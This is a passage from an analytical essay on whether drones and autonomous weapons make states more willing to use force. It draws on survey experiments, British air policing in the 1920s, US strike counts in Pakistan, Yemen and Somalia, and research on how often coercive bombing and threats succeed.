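Lin-Greenberg tested the second half of this with the 78 officers. In the scenario, a militarily strong regional power had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace, either a U-2 with a pilot or a Global Hawk drone. The officers could do nothing, protest, impose sanctions, stage a show of force or bomb the missile site. If the pilot had died, 81 per cent chose a show of force or bombing, compared with 53 per cent if American forces had rescued the pilot and 37 per cent if the aircraft was a drone. An attack on a crewed aircraft seems to count as more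 serious even when nobody dies, perhaps because the attacker was willing to kill. These percentages are rough because each group had only 19 to 21 officers.

The public version, with 1,609 respondents, also varied the rival's strength. After the loss of a drone, 24 per cent wanted a military response against a weak rival and 16 per cent against a strong one. Drones therefore restrain retaliation somewhat less reliably when the rival is weak. The effect is still considerable, since 46 per cent wanted a military response after a weak rival had killed a pilot.

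In the corresponding war game, none of the four teams that lost an uncrewed Predator answered with an air strike. One player asked where to bury the survivors. Three other teams lost an MC-12 and its crew of four. Two of these teams planned retaliatory strikes, and the third would have attacked only forces that interfered with recovering the bodies. Two of the three sent troops across the border for the recovery. Seven teams are too few for statistical analysis, but the players' discussions help explain the survey answers.

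The absence of a crew also makes drones more tempting targets. Players facing an unidentified crewed aircraft wondered whether its pilot was lost or defecting, while those facing a drone more readily assumed hostile intent. Lin-Greenberg's surveys and the CNAS experiment found the same tendency:

| Decision | Participants | Crewed aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot down an intruder | Officers (Lin-Greenberg) | 10% | 51% |
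| Shoot down an intruder | US public (Lin-Greenberg) | 9% | 36% |
| Shoot down an intruder | US public (CNAS) | 45% | 72% |
| Respond to a loss with force | Officers (Lin-Greenberg) | 81% (pilot killed) | 37% |
| Respond to a loss with force | US public, weak rival (Lin-Greenberg) | 46% (pilot killed) | 24% |
| Respond to a loss with force | US public (CNAS) | 64% | 23% |

In the CNAS experiment, responding with force meant shooting down the next military aircraft the other country sent, whether crewed or uncrewed. The differences in the Indian sample were in the same direction as those in the American sample for both decisions, but they were small and not statistically significant. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that Indians may be more used to cross-border clashes because of Kashmir.

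Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones will make confrontations more frequent but that these are unlikely to escalate. Total escalation could still rise, even if each confrontation is less dangerous. If the officers' answers were the probabilities of a launch, a shootdown and a military response, a crisis would go through all three steps about 3 per cent of the time with crewed aircraft (0.31 × 0.10 × 0.81) and 12 per cent of the time with drones (0.63 × 0.51 × 0.37). The American public's answers in the CNAS experiment give 12 per cent with crewed aircraft and 9 per cent with drones. If only 10 per cent had approved of sending crewed aircraft, the figure for crewed aircraft would fall to 3 per cent, again below the figure for drones. The calculation is crude, because approval is not a probability and the officers' three answers come from different scenarios, but it shows that restraint after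 a loss may not offset the extra launches and shootdowns.

Many weak states can't shoot down a high-flying drone, so an intervening state rarely has to decide how to respond to losing one. That leaves the greater willingness to use force in the first place. These experiments also measure how people react to losing a machine, as in 2015, when Russia practically ignored Turkey's downing of one of its drones. They don't measure how a country reacts when a drone kills its citizens, and the aircraft lost in Lin-Greenberg's retaliation scenarios were unarmed. People under attack have much the same reason to retaliate whether or not the aircraft has a crew.

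### Autonomy, accuracy and blame

People are warier of autonomous weapons than of remotely piloted ones, but information about accuracy can change their minds. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, tested this in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The study varied the stated risk of misidentifying targets and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary from their institute, Peace Research Center Prague, support was highest in China, but people in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk. The identity of the enemy made no significant difference. However, an aggressive state has already given others a reason to fight it, so the result may not apply to a weak state that threatens nobody.

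In an earlier experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) asked 999 Americans to choose between a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one for a counterinsurgency operation with a United Nations mandate. Most of the aversion to the autonomous drone could be changed. Opinion shifted rapidly in its favour when participants were told that its risk of hitting the wrong target was even slightly lower than that of the remotely controlled drone. A government could presumably win support in the same way by announcing a low error rate, whether or not the figure was true, and might keep that support until the mistakes became public.

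Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka also tested a common objection to autonomous weapons, that nobody would be responsible if a machine killed the wrong people. Telling participants that military commanders would be accountable for civilian deaths did not increase support for the weapons. The experiment does not show whether voters would blame a president less for a machine's mistake than for a pilot's. If they would, autonomy could lower the threshold for intervention by making civilian deaths less politically damaging. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity, which better accuracy cannot address, increases opposition.

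The broadest recent evidence is from a non-experimental survey. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the answers of 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a fully autonomous system that finds and destroys enemy units. The autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in Britain (3.89). Support for military AI was much higher among people who expected AI to benefit society and, to a lesser degree, among those with hawkish views. People opposed in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions rated the autonomous system lower, but their views of the six uses as a whole differed little from other people's.

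These ratings look more favourable than those in older polls. In 2018, Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* found that only 22 per cent supported using such weapons in war. The two surveys can't establish a trend, because they covered different countries and asked different questions. Jungherr and colleagues described a defence system destroying enemy units on a battlefield, which is easier to accept than a machine sent to attack another country. They expect an offensive version would have met stronger principled opposition.

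Polls also mix up attitudes to autonomy with attitudes to weapons. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Horowitz points out that a pacifist will reject an autonomous weapon because it is a weapon. His earlier experiment found that opposition weakened substantially when autonomous weapons were more useful militarily than the alternatives. There is less evidence on elites, but Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite surveys of AI researchers and American local officials that also indicate aversion to autonomous weapons.

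Someone can prefer a remotely piloted drone to an autonomous one and still support a war fought with either. *Algorithmic Aversion?* covers the choice of weapon for an operation already under way, and Jungherr and colleagues asked which uses of AI are appropriate. Neither study measured willingness to begin an intervention. In the RAND dissertation, which did cover intervention, robots made no significant difference. So far there is no experimental evidence that autonomy makes the public more willing to intervene than remote control does, and a weapon with a reputation for errors could make the public less willing.

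### Weak goals, civilian deaths and hostile states

Nearly all of these experiments gave the attacker a good reason to act. Lin-Greenberg chose chemical weapons so that respondents would not question whether force was justified, CNAS described the territorial dispute in its scenario as important, and the operation in *Algorithmic Aversion?* had a UN mandate. Yet any additional interventions that precise autonomous force leads to would probably be mainly over smaller stakes.

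A low chance of success is the nearest substitute for a weak goal, because both reduce the expected gain qV. In Lin-Greenberg's second experiment, drones gained about 24 points over ground troops whether success was likely or not, so the effect persisted when the expected gain fell. But people may treat a worthwhile goal that is unlikely to be achieved differently from a weak goal, and they may reject a trivial war whatever the weapon. Walsh and Schulzke observe that the public values some military objectives more than others and that these values change as threats change. An effect measured for one goal is therefore a poor guide to the effect for another.

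The evidence on civilian deaths is mostly indirect. Walsh and Schulzke describe a divided literature in which some researchers conclude that Americans barely consider foreign civilians, while more recent work finds that many people give them considerable weight. The strong response to misidentification in the experiments on autonomous weapons supports the more recent work, since a misidentified target may well be a civilian. Lin-Greenberg's scenarios about starting an operation mentioned no civilian deaths, so they can't show whether drones would keep their advantage over crewed aircraft if both killed the same number of bystanders. Crew safety would still favour the drone, but it might matter less to people who were also thinking about civilian deaths.

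The effect extends to attacks on states. Lin-Greenberg and CNAS both used hostile states in their scenarios, and in *Mind over Metal* it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a state or a terrorist group. Most of the research is American, however. In *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025) point out that little is known about attitudes in other countries, so they ran experiments in Italy, Poland and Germany.

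### From approval to a decision

Public approval does not reliably predict what officials will recommend. In Lin-Greenberg's chemical weapons scenario, the public hardly distinguished between troops, bombers and drones, while the officers were about eight times as likely to recommend a drone strike as a ground raid.

The second experiment did find that drones had a clear effect on public opinion, but the political consequences depend on how leaders take opinion into account. A majority approved of every kind of force, including ground troops, when success was likely, and no kind had majority approval when success was unlikely. A president who acted only with majority support would therefore have made the same decision with or without drones. But drones cut disapproval from 72 to 51 per cent when success was unlikely and from 28 to 12 per cent when it was likely, so a president who worried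 about the size of the opposition would have been freer to act.

Some evidence suggests that leaders pay attention to public opinion. Lin-Greenberg later found (2021) that public resistance makes officers wary of recommending force, and other researchers have found that polling data can change politicians' views on international issues. These findings support a link between opinion and policy but don't show how strong it is in a real crisis. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe how policymakers turn opinion into policy.

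A leader's own attitude to risk may matter more than the average voter's. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider have argued that presidents' attitudes to risk shape their choice of uncrewed weapons. Another of their studies, as Lin-Greenberg describes it, examined the preferences of military controllers who direct air strikes during combat, which is far removed from deciding whether to intervene. The war game gives one example of how attitudes to risk work in a group. A team was about to send only a Predator when a Special Forces veteran argued that pilots are more aware of their surroundings than a drone's limited sensors allow, and the team added the crewed aircraft. Aversion to risk will lead people to favour the drone if they fear casualties, but it may not if they fear failure.

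Public opinion can restrain a strike beforehand only if the public knows about the plan or leaders expect the public to find out. Participants in these experiments learned of the plan, the weapon and often the odds before any attack, whereas voters usually hear of a real strike afterwards, if at all. When a government acts in secret, the preferences of officers and officials matter most. The best experimental evidence on their preferences about starting an attack comes from 78 Americans, none of whom had the authority to order one.

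## How often states use force once they have precise remote weapons

The officers and voters in the experiments were judging imaginary crises. Records of real operations avoid that problem, but they show only what governments did with the weapons they had, not what they would have done without them. The longest record begins in the 1920s, when Britain started policing parts of its empire from the air. The aircraft had crews, and their aim was poor. On India's North-West Frontier in November 1928, 102 of 182 bombs missed the target villages, according to Corum's *Air Control*. British air control is therefore evidence about cheap, low-risk force but not about precision.

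### Air control in the British Empire

Mohammed Abdullah Hassan led an armed movement against foreign rule in British Somaliland for twenty years. According to Roe's *Air Power in British Somaliland, 1920*, four ground campaigns against him between 1901 and 1905 cost just over £3 million, and 400 British and more than 1,000 colonial troops died. In 1909 the British government ruled out another campaign as too expensive. After the First World War the head of the army estimated that a new one would need at least two divisions and several million pounds, but the Royal Air Force proposed using a handful of bombers and the troops already there. The operation in early 1920 took three weeks and cost about £83,000. Viscount Milner, the Colonial Secretary, said that without the hopes placed in the airmen "the campaign would never have been undertaken".

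Ministers rarely say so plainly that a weapon led to an additional use of force. But the aircraft achieved less than the difference in price suggests. Hassan's force had shrunk from some 6,000 fighters in 1913 to fewer than 1,000, it had settled in stone forts that were easy targets, and soldiers on camels carried out much of the campaign. A ground campaign in 1920 might have cost far less than the army predicted. But ministers had to decide using the estimates they had, and they would accept only the RAF's.

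Iraq, which Britain governed under a League of Nations mandate, was a much larger commitment. After an expensive revolt in 1920, the RAF took command of all British forces there in October 1922. Hansard (1926), the record of Parliament, gives the army's spending on Iraq in a written answer and the RAF's in the following day's record.

| Financial year | Army (£ million) | RAF (£ million) | Total (£ million) |
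|---|---|---|---|
| 1919–20 | 45.3 | 0.8 | 46.1 |
| 1920–21 | 37.1 | 1.1 | 38.1 |
| 1921–22 | 19.3 | 1.3 | 20.6 |
| 1922–23 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 1923–24 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1924–25 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 1925–26 (estimate) | 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

Spending fell by more than 90%, but about 60% of the fall came before the financial year in which the RAF took over. Britain was sending its wartime army home anyway, and the army's figures for the first two years include operations in Persia. A conference in Cairo had recommended air control in March 1921, so the plan may have hastened the withdrawal. The aircraft probably made some of the early savings possible, but the accounts don't show how much.

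Soldiers also stayed in Iraq while it was under air control. Hansard's *Iraq military forces* lists one British infantry battalion, two Indian battalions, and ten battalions of Iraqi troops and local levies. Both aircraft and cheaper soldiers had replaced many of the British troops.

Whether air control reduced imperial policing or extended it depends on whether one counts individual expeditions or whole occupations. Corum estimates that Britain mounted hundreds and probably thousands of punitive expeditions between 1840 and 1940, in which troops typically marched to a rebellious village, burned houses and crops, and left. Bombing largely took over this task from ground troops, but it also seems to have prolonged the occupation of Iraq. Some people in Britain wanted to hand the mandate back, and Arnold Wilson, who had headed the civil administration, wrote that using the RAF "made it possible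 to retain the Mandate", according to Hoffman's *British Air Power in Peripheral Conflict, 1919-1976* (1989).

Lord Thomson, an air minister of the period, described the choice differently, naming complete occupation by ground forces as one alternative to bombing (reprinted in the BBC's *The 1920s British air bombing campaign in Iraq*). Wilson's account fits the politics better, since a government desperate to save money was unlikely to pay for a complete occupation. Satia (2014) argues in *Drones* that officials chose a cheap method partly so that taxpayers would not restrain them.

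Low cost also made it possible to bomb over small stakes. In Iraq the RAF attacked tribes that refused to pay taxes. The Colonial Office thought this heavy-handed, but the high commissioner insisted on it. Corum found no evidence that the French, who had a similar doctrine in Syria and Morocco, ever bombed anyone over taxes. Such raids evidently required officials who considered unpaid taxes worth bombing over, as well as aircraft.

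### American strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia

The American drone campaigns began with a strike in Yemen in 2002 and reached Pakistan in 2004. New America, a Washington think tank, counts 414 strikes in Pakistan: 48 under President George W. Bush, 353 under Obama and 13 under Trump, the last in 2018. Strikes there peaked at 122 in 2010.

Evidence from Pakistan suggests that drone strikes both replaced other uses of force and added to them. In mid-2008 Bush approved commando raids there without the Pakistani government's prior agreement. After commandos carried out one that September, Pakistan protested loudly, and the United States stopped the raids and increased drone strikes. Some of those strikes plausibly replaced raids, but it is hard to believe that all 122 strikes in 2010 did. The number fell by more than half by 2012, as relations with Pakistan soured and al-Qaeda had fewer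 leaders left there. Obama's stricter rules, which required near-certainty that no civilians would die, date from May 2013, so they cannot have started the decline.

Looser rules don't guarantee a high number of strikes either. Trump relaxed the rules in 2017, and US Central Command reported 131 strikes on al-Qaeda and Islamic State in Yemen that year. In 2018, under the same president and policy, it reported 36.

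The most recent figures are for Somalia. New America's *So This Is What ‘America First’ Looks Like* gives totals for Obama, Trump's first term and Biden, and The Nation (2026) cites New America's figure for Bush. Army Times' *US carried out nearly 50 strikes in Somalia so far this year* (2026) and DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) report US Africa Command (AFRICOM) numbers for 2025 and 2026.

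| Period | Strikes in Somalia | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bush (from 2007) | 11 | about 5 |
| Obama | 48 | 6 |
| Trump, first term | 219 | 55 |
| Biden | 51 | 13 |
| 2025 | 124 | 124 |
| 2026, to 1 December | at least 104 | about 113 |

AFRICOM counted 10 strikes in 2024. After the jump in 2025, the pace stayed high in early 2026 and then slowed. There were 49 strikes by the start of April and about 55 more over the next eight months. The official total may be too low. DeCamp also cites a Guardian investigation into a covert drone campaign that the United States and the United Arab Emirates are waging in Puntland, in the north-east.

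Both large increases followed changes in the approval rules. Semafor's *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* reports that in 2017 the Pentagon lowered the threshold for strikes, moved approval from the White House to lower levels of command and required less certainty about civilian casualties. Under Biden, American aircraft struck mostly to defend partner forces in immediate danger. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 111 Airstrikes in Somalia* reports that Trump loosened the restrictions again in 2025. The weapons hardly changed in these years. Drones may have made the later numbers possible, but they don't explain the increase, because Obama also had armed drones and ordered six strikes a year.

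General Dagvin Anderson, AFRICOM's commander, instead attributes the high numbers to continued militant activity and to offensives by Somali forces, especially in Puntland, where they had cornered Islamic State's leaders (Dawan Africa, *AFRICOM says increased Somalia strikes driven by pressure on militants*, 2026). Offensives do create targets, but the United States declared only 19 strikes in 2023, even though the Somali government had launched a major offensive against al-Shabaab, the country's largest militant group, in August 2022.

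The new front in Puntland also explains only part of the increase. Of the first 101 strikes in 2025, 59 were against Islamic State, according to Garowe Online's *U.S. airstrikes in Somalia soar to more than 100 under Trump*. The other 42 alone were more than four times the 2024 total. Anderson's explanation can account for part of the rise, but the looser rules probably account for much of the rest.

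### Testing for substitution in Somalia

Strikes that replaced riskier operations would leave different traces from strikes that came on top of them:

| Evidence | If strikes substitute | If strikes add |
|---|---|---|
| Raids and other riskier operations | Fall as strikes rise | Stay level or rise |
| All operations together | Stay roughly level | Rise |
| Importance of the targets | Enough to justify a raid | Lower on average |
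| Planning records | A riskier attack was ready | Nobody proposed one |

Strikes in Somalia seem to have added to the use of force rather than replaced raids. They rose by 114 between 2024 and 2025, and there is no sign that American forces had previously been carrying out nearly that many raids a year. Raids may also have continued. New America cites local reports from 2025 of dozens of US Special Forces soldiers in an hours-long gunfight in the north-east. Garowe Online reports that in another operation, Reaper drones fired missiles at fighters around a cave before ten helicopters attacked. AFRICOM has not confirmed the gunfight and denied that troops landed from the helicopters, so the record of raids is much less reliable than the record of strikes.

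Trump withdrew most of the roughly 700 US troops in Somalia by January 2021, and Biden sent several hundred back in 2022. If drones had been substituting for soldiers, strikes should have increased in between, but they became rarer. This is only weak evidence against substitution, because Biden tightened the rules for approving strikes while the troops were gone.

New America's *The Three Kinds of Declared U.S. Strikes in Somalia in 2023* finds that only 3 of that year's 19 strikes were aimed at leaders. Those three might have replaced raids, since commandos also go after leaders and killed a senior Islamic State figure in a Somali cave that January. Most of the other strikes probably defended partner forces under attack, which raids could not have done because they take days to prepare. Without air support, those forces would have had to fight on alone or retreat.

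Planning records would show whether remote strikes replaced other operations, but governments seldom publish the options they rejected. A rare exception is an alleged drug boat in the Caribbean, which Trump chose to destroy although he could have had it intercepted (Finucane 2025). For Somalia, the available evidence suggests that most strikes did not replace ground raids.

### Whether crewed aircraft would have done the same

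Crewed aircraft are a more plausible alternative to drones than commandos are. Al-Shabaab has little that can reach a jet at altitude, so removing the pilot saves few American lives. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists gunships, attack helicopters, naval guns and cruise missiles alongside drones among the weapons used there, so the strike totals include more than drone strikes. The 2025 surge began on 1 February with an attack by jets from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Israel said in 2018 that it had hit more than 200 Iranian targets in Syria in two years, and it relied heavily on crewed jets even though Syria had working air defences.

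On this view, the threshold fell when aircraft became safe to use against weak opponents, and drones later took over missions that pilots were already flying or would have flown. British experience supports this view, since biplanes alone persuaded ministers to approve a campaign they had refused for ten years. The argument works well for a planned strike on a known camp. If the chance of losing a pilot is one in ten thousand, reducing it to zero can hardly decide whether a president acts.

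Crewed jets are less suited to missions that depend on waiting. A Reaper can circle for most of a day, while a jet needs refuelling, a nearby base or carrier, and a team ready to rescue its crew. Support for a partner under sudden attack often depends on already having an aircraft overhead. Crewed jets also make secrecy harder. The CIA ran the campaign in Pakistan without officially acknowledging it, which would have been impossible if an American pilot had been captured. The officers in Lin-Greenberg's chemical weapons scenario also preferred drones to bombers, but a crew in that scenario faced far more danger than one over Somalia.

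Crewed aircraft could therefore have carried out many of the drone strikes in Somalia, but fewer of those in Pakistan. Counting these strikes in each country would require mission logs that show which aircraft were available, how long each drone had observed its target and whether commanders had considered using a jet.

### Crewed and uncrewed missions in the same rivalries

Another comparison comes from governments that have lost both drones and crewed aircraft. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and China shot down dozens of American military aircraft outside combat zones. Lin-Greenberg found that Washington generally refused to acknowledge lost drones, even when its rivals paraded the wreckage through their capitals. When it lost crews, Washington usually sent strong diplomatic protests, and it mobilised forces on a large scale after North Korea shot down a Navy reconnaissance plane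 in 1969. Russia followed the same pattern in 2015. It ignored the loss of a drone, but after Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later and a pilot died, it bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, struck a Turkish supply convoy and imposed sanctions.

These cases have real stakes, unlike the surveys, but governments did not choose between drones and crewed aircraft at random. They tend to send drones on the missions they most want to be able to deny, so their silence after a loss may be due as much to the mission as to the absence of a crew. Most of the American flights were also for reconnaissance, so they provide little evidence about the willingness to bomb a weak state.

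Lin-Greenberg developed the argument in *The Remote Revolution* (2025), which predicts more frequent but milder confrontations. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he says that countries are "increasing the range of situations in which leaders are willing to deploy military force". According to the Center for International Policy's *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, his cases of Israeli clashes with Syria and the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah show that drones give leaders an option between a symbolic warning and a heavy attack. That option can add an operation where a leader would otherwise have settled for a warning, or replace a heavier one.

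In a critical note on the book, Alnajar objects that Lin-Greenberg studies single incidents and never judges whether drones, by making confrontations more frequent but less escalatory, increase or reduce violence overall. The case studies also stop in May 2022, before Iran's drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024 and most of Russia's drone bombardment of Ukrainian cities. A confrontation that starts with a drone can grow quickly. In February 2018 an Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria, Israel sent jets in response, and Syria shot one down. The pilot survived, but Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences. Losing the jet may have provoked the heavier response, as Lin-Greenberg's theory predicts, but Israel had sent the jet because the drone crossed the border.

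### States that acquire armed drones

Broader datasets could show whether countries intervene more after they acquire precise remote weapons. *Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (Kushi and Toft, 2023) counts almost 400 American interventions from 1776 to 2019, half of them after 1950 and more than a quarter after the Cold War. This implies a rise from roughly two and a half a year between 1950 and 1990 to about three and a half since. But the United States first fired a missile from a drone in combat in 2001, about a decade after the Cold War ended, and the Soviet collapse had already removed the rival most able to oppose its interventions. The trend is consistent with a lower threshold for intervention but can't show that weapons lowered it.

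Comparing states that buy armed drones with similar states that don't would be more convincing than looking at buyers alone. Suppose a state intervenes twice in the ten years before it acquires drones and four times in the ten years after, while similar states without drones go from two interventions to three. The estimated effect of the drones is then one extra intervention instead of two. Even that estimate may be misleading, because governments that face insurgents or expect a war have more reason to buy drones, so the threat could have caused both the purchase and the fighting.

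*Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022), by Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, traces the worldwide spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019 and finds that China's entry into the export market in 2011 helped non-democracies in particular to acquire them. The study doesn't examine what buyers did with their drones, but it suggests a way to address reverse causation, the possibility that states acquire drones because they already plan to intervene. A new supplier changes access for reasons that have little to do with any one buyer's disputes. If countries that gained access through China began to intervene more than otherwise similar countries that did not, reverse causation would be a less likely explanation. Researchers would still have to rule out that Chinese loans, other arms or diplomatic support made the difference.

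In Turkey's case, it is hard to separate the effect of armed drones on the use of force from the effect of the threat the country faced. Turkey has used armed drones against the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) at home and in Iraq since 2016. But it had sent some 35,000 troops into northern Iraq against the PKK in 1995, long before it had armed drones, and the conflict flared up again in 2015, before the drone strikes began. Turkey also invaded parts of northern Syria with ground forces in 2016, 2018 and 2019. Its willingness to use force against neighbours clearly did not depend on drones, though they may have allowed it to strike more often between ground operations.

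Libya is a better candidate for a case where drones led states to use force they otherwise would not have used. In 2019 and 2020 Turkey helped the government in Tripoli with drones, military advisers and Syrian fighters, while the United Arab Emirates flew Chinese-made armed drones for the opposing side. Neither country had to send a large army of its own to a distant war. But Turkey also had a maritime deal with Tripoli to protect, and its parliament approved sending troops in January 2020, so it may have been willing to take more risk than using drones involved.

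## How often strikes and threats change a weaker state's policy

A government can strike often without getting what it wants. The chance of getting the political result, q in the threshold rule C/q, matters as much to a decision to intervene as the cost of force. Researchers have estimated q by counting how often the target gave in across dozens or hundreds of cases in which one state bombed or threatened another. In most of these cases the target was a government, whereas most drone strikes have been against militants.

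### Four ways to coerce from the air

In *Bombing to Win*, Pape (1996) describes four strategies of coercive bombing. Punishment hurts civilians by bombing cities or wrecking the services people depend on. The Italian air theorist Giulio Douhet expected people under bombardment to rise up and demand an end to the war. A risk strategy raises the harm step by step, with pauses for negotiation, so that the government concedes to avoid further harm. Denial targets the army, its supplies and its weapons plants until the government concludes that it cannot take or hold the disputed territory. Decapitation targets leaders and their communications in the hope of killing the ruler, encouraging a coup or an uprising, or cutting the army off from its commanders.

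Pape warns against confusing how efficiently bombs destroy targets with whether the destruction achieves a political goal. Precise weapons seem well suited to decapitation, since many of its targets are no bigger than a room, and to risk strategies, since an attacker can destroy a chosen part of a power grid and threaten the rest. But a government that can endure the loss of its power stations will endure it however many bombs it took to destroy them. American bombing knocked out roughly nine-tenths of electricity generation in North Korea, North Vietnam and Iraq, and Pape attributes no uprising to it.

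Restraint can even weaken the threat of punishment. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi officials said the limited strikes had convinced them that no heavy bombardment of Baghdad was coming. They thought, "hold tight and the Americans will go away".

### When bombing succeeded

Pape tested these ideas on 33 bombing campaigns between 1917 and 1991, splitting some to make 40 cases. He counted a success when the target met the attacker's demands before its final defeat. He rated civilians as highly vulnerable if at least 1 per cent of the population might die, and an army as highly vulnerable if the country's leaders could no longer be sure of taking or holding the territory, even with extra measures.

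| | Army highly vulnerable | Army less vulnerable | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians highly vulnerable | 6 of 8 succeeded | 2 of 8 succeeded | 50% |
| Civilians less vulnerable | 8 of 9 succeeded | 0 of 15 succeeded | 33% |
| Success rate | 82% | 9% | 40% |

Both successes against less vulnerable armies involved nuclear threats. Without the four nuclear cases, bombing succeeded in 12 of the 15 cases where the army was highly vulnerable and in none of the other 21. Among these cases, the danger to civilians made no difference. Pape judged each army's vulnerability himself, which is a weakness because a researcher who knows that a government gave in may be more likely to conclude that its army was beaten.

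Horowitz and Reiter's *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001) extended the period to 1999. It used probit analysis, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of success when the others stay the same. According to The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013), they counted 53 attempts, of which 19 (36 per cent) succeeded. Success was more likely when the target was militarily vulnerable and less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leadership. Civilian vulnerability had no effect, nor did whether the target was a democracy or a dictatorship. Many of their cases must also be on Pape's list, so their result is more a check on his method than independent evidence.

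Denial usually takes a lot of resources. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), Pape writes that coercion, even when it works, seldom takes far fewer resources or much less time than defeating the enemy outright. The method he recommends requires an army as well as aircraft. Ground troops force the enemy to concentrate, which exposes it to bombing. If it scatters to avoid the bombs, the troops can defeat it piece by piece. Precision has made the bombing much more effective, because aircraft can now reliably destroy tanks, command posts and supply bridges.

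The ground troops can come from a local partner. In Bosnia in 1995, 100,000 Croat and Bosnian Muslim soldiers attacked the Bosnian Serb army while American aircraft bombed it. A strong state with a capable partner can therefore keep its own losses low and still have a fair chance of success. Without a partner, it has to rely mainly on punishment, risk or decapitation, which have a poor record.

Pape's 40 per cent may be too low for the smallest interventions. He left out cases in which the target lost little by complying or the attacker had a near-monopoly of force, because they would not help him choose between theories. One was Britain's bombing of Quteibi tribesmen in Aden in 1934 to make them pay a $500 fine and hand over some criminals. He acknowledges that this kind of bombing worked for Britain in practice. When force is easier to use, small demands on very weak opponents become more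 attractive, so the cases Pape omitted are among the most relevant to the threshold for intervention.

### Hitting the target without getting the result

Limited strikes have succeeded militarily far more often than politically. In *Between Threats and War*, Zenko (2010) examined 36 limited American operations from 1991 to mid-2009, including the no-fly zones over Iraq, the attacks on Sudan and Afghanistan in August 1998, and the 2002 drone strike in Yemen. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, such operations usually involve destroying equipment or facilities or causing casualties, and do not try to control territory. The 36 operations achieved just over half of their military objectives but less than 6 per cent of their political ones.

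This gap matters because precision directly improves only the chance of military success, while the threshold depends on the chance of political success. A leader who mistakes the chance of hitting the target, about one half, for the chance of getting the political result will act whenever the stake is worth more than twice the operation's cost. If the real chance is 6 per cent, the operation is worthwhile only when the stake is worth more than about 17 times the cost. Jackson (2026) argues in *An Unlearned Lesson* that American and Israeli leaders have often made this kind of mistake in the Middle East by assuming that military power would bring political change. Zenko expected the United States to keep relying on limited force, partly because it could strike precisely from a safe distance.

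Some of the operations were against militants, so the 6 per cent figure does not measure how often force coerces governments. Officials may also announce political goals that nobody expects a single raid to achieve. Destroying a weapons plant can be useful even if the government that built it keeps the same policy. If the military result is worth 3 to the attacker, an operation that costs 1 and works half the time is worth launching even with no political effect.

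### Threats that weaker states refuse

A successful threat changes a state's policy without having to be carried out. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change, such as giving up territory, and threatened force if it refused. It leaves out threats made during wars and threats against armed groups, and it records voluntary compliance separately from what the challenger later took by force. The 1990 threat against Iraq over Kuwait therefore counts as a failure, even though an American-led coalition then drove Iraq's army out. Targets complied fully in 87 of the 210 cases, or 41 per cent.

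| Circumstances of the threat | Full compliance |
|---|---|
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 59 of 163 (36%) |
| Challenger spent less | 28 of 47 (60%) |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 6 of 33 (18%) |
| Challenger had no nuclear advantage | 81 of 177 (46%) |
| Challenger mobilised or staged a show of force | 81 of 162 (50%) |
| No show of force | 6 of 48 (13%) |

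Stronger challengers did worse. This fits Sechser's argument that the target of a powerful state has more reason to refuse, because it hopes a reputation for resisting will discourage further demands. But these comparisons don't control for other differences between the cases. A weak state may make threats only when it has good reason to expect success, while a strong one can take more risks.

Shows of force made a large difference, which supports the idea that a threat works better when the challenger gives something up to make it. However, *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford thesis that catalogues American presidents' threats and mobilisations since 1970, reports results that cast doubt on this. Sechser's figures also don't show whether a government would be as impressed by drones overhead as by an army on its border.

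It is puzzling that weak states resist American threats even though the United States carries them out. In *Cheap Threats Has Arrived* (2016), a post announcing her book, Pfundstein Chamberlain writes that the United States has always followed through on threats of this kind. A government that refuses therefore can't assume the threat is a bluff. She argues that such governments expect the Americans to "drop a few bombs and go home".

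Pfundstein Chamberlain's statistical evidence in *Cheap Threats* is thin. The book covers 1945 to 2007, but Sechser notes that its comparison of success rates is based on 19 threats. Six of 11 succeeded during the Cold War, when force was expensive, and two of eight succeeded afterwards. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would still arise by chance about one time in five. After Sechser reclassified three of the Cold War successes as failures, the rates were 27 per cent during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards.

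The success rate depends partly on how researchers judge disputed cases. Pape also counts two of these as successes, a nuclear threat against China in 1953 and the bombing of North Vietnam in 1972. Sechser objects that there is no evidence China ever received the threat, and that North Vietnam had accepted almost the same agreement three months before the bombing. Treating both as failures would lower Pape's overall success rate from 40 to 35 per cent but hardly affect his finding about vulnerable armies.

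### Demands a regime cannot survive granting

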